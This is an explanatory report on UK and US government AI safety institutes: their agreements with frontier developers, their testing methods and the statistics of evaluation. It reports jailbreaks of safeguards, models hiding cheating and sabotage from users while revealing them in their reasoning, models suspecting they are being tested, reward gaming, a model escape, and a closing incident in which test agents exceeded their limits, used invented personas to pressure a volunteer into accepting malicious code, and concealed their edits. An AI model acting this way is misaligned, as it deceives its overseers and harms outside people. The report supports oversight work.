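# Government AI safety institutes and their access to frontier AI developers: who may speak, to whom, and on what terms

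## What are AI safety institutes, and why do they depend on developers?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most advanced AI models, called frontier models, and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and countries including Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore, France and Australia have since set up their own. Frontier models come from a few companies, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Neither the British nor the American institute has statutory power to make these developers hand over a model, so most of what the institutes learn about unreleased models depends on the developers' consent.

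The British institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), set the pattern for later ones. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the jobs of evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between developers, governments, academics and the public. In an evaluation, testers might try to get a model to help with a cyberattack or dangerous chemistry, or try to break the safeguards that should make it refuse. They also check whether the model can do things that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself to other machines. The department said that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test, that the institute would not declare any system safe, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions.

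An institute lacks a regulator's legal power to demand information, set requirements or impose penalties. If AISI's testers find that a model gives real help to someone making a weapon, they can tell the developer and ministers, but the developer decides what to do about it. Ministers have shown little interest in changing this. In response to a parliamentary question in July 2025 about statutory powers for AISI, Clark (2025) said in *AI Security Institute* that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, took the same position in October on a question about binding regulatory functions. Regulation at the point of use doesn't determine who examines a model before anyone uses it, and AISI does that testing at developers' invitation. The European Union's AI Office, which belongs to the same international network as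 the institutes, does have enforcement powers over developers.

Assessors outside government, such as METR and Apollo Research, do work that overlaps with that of the institutes. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that developers can limit these assessors' access and dispense with their evaluations. An institute without statutory powers is not much better off, but it does have direct access to ministers and to the state's own knowledge. Some tests of national security risks require very sensitive information, which is why the British government argued that only governments could run them.

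A developer's own safety team sees far more than any of these outsiders because its members work beside the people who train the model and can test it at every stage. But they also work for a company with a product to release. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed that developers' safety research followed no common standard, and that nobody outside the companies could verify the results of their evaluations.

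### Origins and names

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, the government made the taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. The United States created its own institute at the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network of such institutes. The network has since dropped "safety" from its title and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

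Both founding members also dropped the word "safety". In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change, but the announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The 2023 paper had listed biased outputs among the things to evaluate, so the remit did narrow. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Lutnick presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged the body's primary role to be more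 or less the same as before.

CAISI got its third name in early October 2026. Executive Order 14434, of 29 September, had directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST announced that it was updating its terminology to comply, according to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*. The body's NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and a Reuters report of 12 October, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, already uses the new name. CAISI remains the more useful abbreviation because nearly all of the body's record so far dates from its time under that name.

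Sources also disagree about where the AI Security Institute (AISI) sits in the British government. It is now in the Cabinet Office. In July 2026 the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* lists AISI among the functions that moved to the centre of government. The confusion arose because AISI's website still described it as a directorate of the old department months after the move.

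### Money and staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger than CAISI. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, and in October 2026 the British government promised it a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July. The Associated Press puts CAISI's annual budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. AISI's budget also covers a broad research programme, so the figures don't measure testing capacity alone, but the United States, which has most of the frontier developers, spends far less on examining them.

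A bill meant to narrow the gap would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a hearing that people qualified to do this testing can easily earn more in the private sector.

AISI has had more success with recruitment, and its senior staff include several people from the companies it tests. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced the promotion of Leung, who used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Christopher Summerfield, a research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Someone who has worked at a developer has a fair idea of which tests it runs and what records it keeps,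 though that knowledge presumably goes out of date quickly.

CAISI also has problems that more funding would not solve. In June 2026, administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November it had no permanent director, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. The Associated Press wrote that it had stopped publishing research, but this slightly overstates the change, because NIST has since released a draft CAISSI guide to measuring how much AI improves what a person can do, open for comment until February 2027, and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

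### The information problem

Suppose a developer runs forty internal tests on a new model, three go badly, and it sends an institute a summary of the other thirty-seven. Every sentence in the summary is true, but the officials who read it can't tell that anything is missing. The institute relies on the developer to tell it how the model was trained, what all forty tests found and what has gone wrong since people started using it.

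Developers acting in good faith may still share too little. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology attributed the "large insight gaps" between industry and everyone else to technical complexity, competitive pressures, legal issues and safety concerns. A rival could profit from learning a training method, for example, and a detailed account of how to break a model's safeguards could help people misuse it. The department also noted that developers lacked clear channels for sharing information with government, and that competition law and worries about intellectual property kept them from sharing it with one another. It hoped that the institute could become a trusted intermediary.

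Three years later, the gap was still wide. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. A UK parliamentary committee then wrote to the government to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents, and how confident the government was that developers were testing their models properly before release. That the committee had to ask such basic questions suggests Parliament did not have good answers to them.

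### The model, the documents and the people

An institute trying to close the gap may ask for access to the developer's model, documents, or staff. These are easy to confuse because all three are called "access", but a developer can grant one freely while restricting the others.

Testers who have access to a model can check it themselves instead of taking the developer's word. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. But a test shows only what the testers managed to elicit, so a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous skill is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The founding paper acknowledged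 that evaluators may underestimate a system.

Anyone can test a model with openly downloadable weights without asking the developer, so these models show how much an institute can learn from the model alone. The AI Security Institute examined two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber abilities were similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. This did not reveal what the developers' own tests had found, or whether anyone at either company had argued against release.

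For the first of those, an institute needs documents: training records, internal test results, incident logs, and plans for monitoring the model in use. Documents can establish what a developer knew and when, which testing the finished model cannot reveal. They also matter for testing. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. The final booking may look correct when checked, while the record of the agent's steps shows a serious mistake. But documents contain only what somebody wrote down, often with a particular reader in mind, and the developer usually picks which ones to send.

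A developer's employees can tell officials what the written records leave out. A researcher can explain why the team dropped a test, whether anyone disagreed with the published conclusion, and what she would look at next with another month. She can also tell officials which document to ask for, which may help them most. But her account will be partial, and her employer may have told her what not to discuss. Officials who have neither the model nor the records will struggle to check what she says.

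Some questions are almost entirely about what people inside a company are seeing. In a letter of 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) briefed Burnham on the growing risks, including developers' accelerating use of AI to build their next models. It advised that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Testing a finished model might show that it could do such work, but not how much of the work its developer has already handed over to AI. Burnham pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records. Chief executives speak for their companies, and an engineer who had watched a training run go wrong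 might have given a different account.

### Candid exchange

Access to staff does not guarantee that they will be frank. In a candid exchange, a developer and its staff volunteer unfavourable facts, and officials can question them and report honestly on the answers. Volunteering matters because officials cannot ask about a test they have never heard of. A developer that answers every question truthfully but offers nothing more could withhold bad results indefinitely.

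The second half of the definition depends on government, because an institute may learn a great deal and still be unable to tell anyone outside government. The White House ordered CAISI to stop publishing model assessments, while OpenAI was among the companies urging officials to preserve CAISI's power. AISI's November letter became public because the Prime Minister asked for it to be published.

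AISI may also have its own reasons for tact. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), answering for the government as AI minister in March, credited close collaboration with industry for the information AISI receives. That is probably right, so if the institute writes a harsh report on one model, it could lose access to the next. Developers do sometimes withhold models. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

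## What do developers agree to give the institutes?

AISI and CAISI test unreleased models from several developers, but the public record of what the developers agreed to consists of summit statements, three short British memoranda and some American press releases. When Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI in September 2026, it did not breach its published memorandum with the British government, which does not cover access before release. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic broke an older promise, because nobody published that promise's terms.

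### The promises of 2023

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded each of them to let British officials test models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June he announced that they would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". His staff then had to work out what "access" meant. It could have meant the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let testers study its internal workings. It could also have meant a copy on secure government hardware, where testers could safely ask about nuclear secrets, or a link to the developer's computers, where the developer's employees might watch the tests.

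The British government asked developers for their models' weights, and they refused. They had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and if Britain got the weights, other governments would want them too. Officials then realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. But a chat interface doesn't show testers what was in a model's training data, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* points out that without knowing this, it is very difficult to assess whether the model has unforeseen or dangerous abilities.

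The two sides also compromised on how closely developers could monitor the tests. Some researchers worried that a developer who could see the tests might adjust a model to pass them. The developers agreed not to log AISI's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. AISI's testers agreed not to type classified information into the models and to ask, for instance, about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. These terms, which a journalist made public, are more specific than anything in the British documents published since.

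The Bletchley summit in November added more companies but little detail. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), political leaders and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models before and after deployment. The statement doesn't specify which models, how long testers would have, or what would happen if a company refused. It makes governments responsible for seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies present were American, so this gave a British institute a weak basis for testing their models, although the statement preserves each government's responsibility to protect its own citizens.

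Official accounts of the same session described its outcome in firmer terms. In the summit chair's statement, the UK government described an agreement on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". Ministers told the UK Parliament that companies had committed to allowing pre-deployment testing.

By the spring of 2024, there were doubts about whether developers were giving the AI Security Institute (AISI) the access they had agreed to. In February, a government spokesperson told the Financial Times, in remarks relayed by China Daily, that testing was under way and that developers should deal with any risks before launch. Politico then reported that AISI had been unable to get some unreleased models. AISI said there was "real engagement" from the leading companies and that it would share more in due course. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024),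 published that May, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the government to list the models AISI had tested and the changes developers had made or declined to make. The committee also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

By January 2025, AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But two months later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before sharing it with AISI. According to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its pledge, and Google replied that it had shared the model with AISI.

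### The American agreements

The U.S. institute signed its first written agreements with developers in August 2024, a memorandum with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to each company's "major new models" before and after release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate models and reduce their risks, and the institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The parties could disagree about which models count as "major," but the timing of access is clearer than in anything the British government had obtained.

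On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told reporters that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's directions. Outsiders can't compare the terms because neither the original nor the updated memoranda are public. The 2024 announcement is about safety throughout, while NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is about national security and lists "the state of international AI competition" among the things the government hopes to understand. The NIST announcement does not name Meta.

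According to the 2026 announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers "frequently" supply reduced-safeguard models, versions with some or all refusals and filters removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do, though the agreements may not require this. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which the British had given up in 2023 when they settled for chat access. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

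A second set of American terms is even more secret. In August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies to go over a voluntary framework for vetting models before release. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House has no plans to publish it. People briefed on the meetings said that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, leaves out open models, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A developer could therefore disagree with the government about whether a model was covered, and the public would have no text to judge the dispute by.

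### The British memoranda

Britain has published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in full. In each, AISI is a small part of a wider agreement on public services, investment and growth.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, signed in February 2025, deals mainly with government services, British startups and science. It mentions AISI in one sentence, in which the two sides agree to continue their research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and to work together to reduce those risks. Under "situational awareness", the government may also use Anthropic's Economic Index, which has data on how people use its models. The index could help officials follow changes in the economy, but they would learn little from it about the results of Anthropic's safety tests.

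OpenAI's commitments are looser. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, published in July 2025, the company agrees to collaborate on understanding and mitigating security risks. This "may include" joint safety research and a new technical information sharing programme with AISI, which leaves open whether OpenAI will set up the programme.

The most specific of the three is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025). Google DeepMind agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange technical information about what the models can do and how they affect the world. The subjects include economic effects, new security risks, and signs that AI progress is accelerating. A year later, AISI was warning the prime minister about that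 acceleration. Sunak used the word "priority" in June 2023, and it still has no definition. The memorandum runs for 36 months.

Each of the three is voluntary and, by its own terms, "not legally binding" and "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so a confidentiality contract could exist alongside it. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts refer to an existing partnership with AISI. The detailed terms are presumably in that partnership's documents, which the government has not released.

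The memoranda include very little on contact with staff. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists "technical discussions" among the things Google DeepMind will do with AISI, along with joint reports and the sharing of models, data and ideas. The planned research covers how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how models affect people's wellbeing, and how AI might affect the labour market. Researchers on the two sides will talk to one another during this work, but none of the three memoranda entitles an AISI official to question a particular employee or gives an employee permission to bring a concern to AISI.

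### The terms side by side

The table sets out what is public. The American column rests on press releases and the British columns on the memoranda themselves.

| Term | US agreements, 2024 and 2026 | UK–Anthropic | UK–OpenAI | UK–Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of access | Before and after release | No mention | No mention | "Priority", with no dates |
| Reduced-safeguard models | Developers often supply them | No mention | No mention | No mention |
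| Classified testing | Yes | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Confidentiality | Secret | No mention | No mention | Data protection law only |
| Feedback to the developer | Yes, on safety improvements | Joint work to reduce risks | Joint work to reduce risks | Joint research |
| Publication of results | Secret | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Length and exit | Secret | No mention | No mention | 36 months, no exit clause |
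| Legally binding | Unknown | No | No | No |

AISI may still get access where a British column is blank. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 before its release in 2025, and that OpenAI fixed them all. OpenAI's memorandum that summer had promised no such access. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that AISI has described "deep system access" from developers, and AISI says its partnerships with them give it "privileged access to their development approaches". Developers have often given more than they promised in public, but they can go back to giving only what they promised, as Anthropic's decision in September 2026 showed.

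The rows on confidentiality and publication matter most to people outside government. AISI often doesn't disclose its results or whether the developer acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Those grounds are reasonable in many cases, but without the agreements, readers can't tell whether a contract requires AISI to withhold this information or AISI chooses to. In the United States, the clearest restriction came from the government itself, in its June 2026 order to CAISI.

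An agreement that binds nobody hardly needs an exit clause. The 36-month term in Google DeepMind's memorandum only sets how long the understanding lasts. AISI's Geoffrey Irving told TIME that AISI wants to preserve its relationships with the developers, and that this concern is hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. He also said that AISI would ask for model weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

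### How the institutes share work

The British and American institutes signed a memorandum with each other in 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* lists plans to develop tests jointly, share information and exchange staff. The US institute built on this in its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic later that year, planning to prepare its feedback to the companies with the British institute.

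The two have since tested models jointly. They found that one version of Claude did better than any other model they had tested at software engineering tasks that could speed up AI research, and that testers could routinely get round its safeguards. NIST reported that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described security improvements they had made after CAISI's work with AISI. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that the partnership with the US government was "very robust" and rested on the two countries' intelligence ties.

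It is less clear how much the institutes may share with each other. At Bletchley, governments planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", which leaves a lot to judgement. A developer that gives CAISI a model with reduced safeguards might well object if the results went to a dozen other governments, and its agreement with CAISI may or may not allow that.

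More countries are signing agreements. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) provides for sharing information and testing practice with AISI. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the Japan AI Safety Institute in October 2025, but the institute's summary, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), covers evaluation methods and does not mention access to models.

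Developers would understandably prefer one process to many. Each additional tester needs accounts, technical support and time before a launch, and may use different methods that give conflicting results. Each additional copy of a model with its safeguards removed is also a security risk. Marta Granados Hernández, who wrote the CEPA article and holds a Google-sponsored policy fellowship, warns of "a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes". Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports a US standards body. Microsoft took a step towards a common process in May 2026, when it announced parallel agreements with both institutes in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

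A single process would be convenient for developers, but it has drawbacks for everyone else, so I don't think convenience settles the matter. If the one institute testing a model misses a danger, no other institute is looking for it. Governments hold different secrets, so one may be able to test for something that another can't. Many also don't want to depend on classified American assessments. Bradley himself doubts that any single evaluator could set standards for the world. Sharing methods while keeping more than one tester would address much of the developers' complaint, but it would not reduce the number of people with access to a model.

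### How well companies keep such promises

Two studies from 2025 assessed voluntary promises of this kind. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 2023 onwards. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

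The companies did much worse on sharing information with governments. Only 2 of the 16, OpenAI and Anthropic, passed, because of their 2024 memoranda with the US institute. All 16 belonged to the institute's consortium, but membership did not count because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through it. Nine of the companies got credit for sharing information with other companies.

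The figure probably understates how much companies shared. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence from the company, and Google got a zero even though TIME reported that it had let AISI test Gemini Ultra before launch. But the test was also lenient, because a company passed if it signed an agreement permitting access, regardless of what it then shared. Google and Microsoft would pass today because of their 2026 agreements with CAISI, and the score would double whether or not officials had learned more.

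*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks set out how each company will identify and control catastrophic risks. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Some shortfall was to be expected, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices. But a company that combined the best practices already in the twelve frameworks would score 54%.

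Much of the problem was vague wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept such commitments. They also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear justification. The British memorandum with OpenAI is also vaguely worded, since a company that "may" set up an information sharing programme complies whether or not it does.

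## What happens when an institute tests a model?

AISI and CAISI both tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. AISI found a way round the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and OpenAI changed them but released the model before AISI could confirm that the changes worked. OpenAI described the tests in its system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, and AISI published its own account, so there is a fuller public record of these tests than of most evaluations.

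### From notice to publication

An evaluation starts when a developer tells the institute that a model is nearly ready and when it hopes to release it. The time until release largely determines how thorough the tests can be. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes a pilot scheme with three levels of effort. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a worrying jump over earlier models, staff spend one to two weeks trying by hand to draw out more of the model's capabilities and devising new attacks. At the third level, experts probe the model at length and may run trials of how much it helps people with a task. This can take several weeks, so ten days' notice doesn't leave enough time for it.

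The developer also supplies the version to test. Training produces saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and the one testers receive may differ from the one the public gets. OpenAI gave each institute a checkpoint representative of the launch version and a second one that refused fewer requests. CAISI's cyber experts worked mainly with the first and switched to the second when the first refused a request. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested the model's knowledge of biology from 2 to 9 April, noted that the checkpoints it received differed slightly from the released model, and planned to repeat its tests.

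Testers normally reach the model through a connection to the developer's computers, so the weights stay with the company. The institute builds the rest of the test, including the tasks, the software that lets the model run commands, and the grading. AISI gave GPT-5.5 a set of cyber tasks, each testing a particular skill. On the expert-level tasks, the model succeeded 66.7% of the time with one attempt per task and 90.5% with five. GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4% and 71.4%. AISI called GPT-5.5 its strongest performer, with the caveat that the margins of error ran from about 13 to 20 percentage points.

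AISI also tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It failed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that it got stuck on the ordinary IT steps that came first. AISI concluded that the model might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company without human help once it had access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a company that has them.

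For the safeguard test, OpenAI supplied a list of malicious cyber requests. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got forbidden answers to every request on the list.

Testers often have questions for the developer's engineers during this work. They may need to know whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, or whether a faulty connection caused a low score. When SecureBio tested an OpenAI model, for example, OpenAI had switched off its biology filters, but the model itself still refused so often on one test that SecureBio could conclude little from the score.

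After testing, the institute gives its written findings to the developer, which can dispute them, fix the faults or release the model anyway. Because the contracts are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a developer may ask for changes to the draft. OpenAI responded to the jailbreak by updating its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final safeguards because the version OpenAI then gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI wrote that separate campaigns by outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified.

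In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. Hashim accepted that the new safeguards might be sound, but thought that no developer should make the final decision on a release with such risks. The criticism seems fair. OpenAI and AISI both disclosed the missing check, but AISI could probably have completed it with a working copy and a little more time, and no rule required OpenAI to wait.

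An exchange in 2025 went better. brainai-pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement from that September, describes repeated rounds of probing, strengthening and retesting. The institutes' reports led OpenAI to fix specific vulnerabilities in products already in use and to improve its monitoring and policy enforcement. Retesting is important because a developer can block the exact prompts in a report and leave the underlying method working.

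OpenAI also does this checking itself. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says that the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, acts on it and retests. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. No institute could match that search, but AISI's six hours of work on the previous model show that a few skilled people can still find what a developer has missed.

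### Why time matters

A model can behave well in one run and badly in the next, even with the same instructions. Suppose that a fault appears in 1 run in 200. The chance that a single run looks clean is 199/200, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (199/200)ⁿ. If the testers can complete 20 runs a day, the figures are:

| Runs | Time needed | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
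|---|---|---|
| 10 | half a day | 5% |
| 100 | 5 days | 39% |
| 140 | 7 days | 50% |
| 500 | 25 days | 92% |

With a week to test, the institute has an even chance of missing the fault. If the public then uses the model a million times under the same conditions, the fault will appear about 5,000 times.

The same arithmetic applies to GPT-5.5's one success in ten attempts at the company network. If its true success rate was 10%, ten attempts would all fail about 35% of the time, and AISI would then have reported that the model couldn't complete the attack. Running hundreds of attempts would have been expensive, because AISI allowed each one up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes). AISI found that performance was still improving at that limit, so testers with a fixed budget have to choose between more attempts and longer ones.

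More runs help only if some of them create the conditions in which the fault appears. If a model misbehaves only when it finds a password on a shared drive, and none of the test environments contains one, ten thousand runs will not reveal the fault.

### What each kind of access can show

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a completed task as a lower bound on what a model can do. A failed test sets no upper bound, so testers want deeper access to find abilities they would otherwise miss. Deeper access also lets them correct scores that are too high because a model cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

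Testers who can only send queries see roughly what a customer sees. A harmful answer proves that the safeguards can fail, but refusals don't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it. Testers also can't rule out that someone more patient would find a jailbreak.

CAISI tested a model with reduced safeguards for national security risks in biology and found no indication of a broad increase over a version of GPT-5 trained to be helpful without refusing. This is useful evidence of what the model can do in the scenarios CAISI tried. Officials also need the safeguard tests, because this result doesn't show how easily a member of the public could get the same help from the released product.

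Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers who can read it may learn why a model did something. Forkast reports that AISI found reading the reasoning essential with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often omitted cheating from its summaries for users while describing it as cheating in its reasoning. In 76% of the cases where it continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it. Reasoning can also show that a model suspects it is being tested. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5's honesty and willingness to follow its instructions, 22.1% of the samples contained clear signs of this suspicion, so the model may have behaved well in some of them because it thought it was being tested.

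The written reasoning may still leave out what matters. If a developer rewards or punishes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its real reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had accidentally done this in a fraction of its training runs. A tester who reads a model's reasoning therefore also needs to know how the developer trained the model, which the reasoning won't show.

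Fine-tuning means giving a finished model extra training. Testers can use it to see whether a modest amount of training removes the safeguards or brings out a skill that ordinary questions did not. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight models that work with proteins, whose developers had tried to make them safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. When fine-tuning fails to produce a dangerous skill, the result applies only to the data and methods the testers used, and an attacker with better data might still succeed.

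With the weights, testers can run a model on their own machines as often as they can afford and examine its internal workings. Anthropic is using these methods on its own models to study three incidents, disclosed on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during outside tests. It is rerunning the models with small changes to their surroundings and inspecting their internal states to find out whether the models had identified the systems as real. At the end of August it didn't have a full answer. Access to the weights makes such questions easier to investigate but doesn't guarantee an answer, and it can't show how well the filters around a released product work.

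An institute can learn from documents and staff how a model came to be the way it is. In the same August post, Anthropic revealed that in February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults. An AISI tester could hardly have discovered these events from the finished model, but if she knew about them, she could look for the habits that models tend to learn from faulty tasks. Records and interviews can't rule out faults that nobody at the company has noticed, so the institute would still have to test the model.

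### AISI's incident of July 2026

In late July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing began to target real people and organisations on the internet. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, the task was to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. To compare two such simulations, AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in total.

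In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's volunteers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI wrote that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding, and that human vigilance had stopped them where no technical barrier would have.

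AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access to let them download tools as a human attacker would, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability, and had not told the agents what they could and couldn't do online. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

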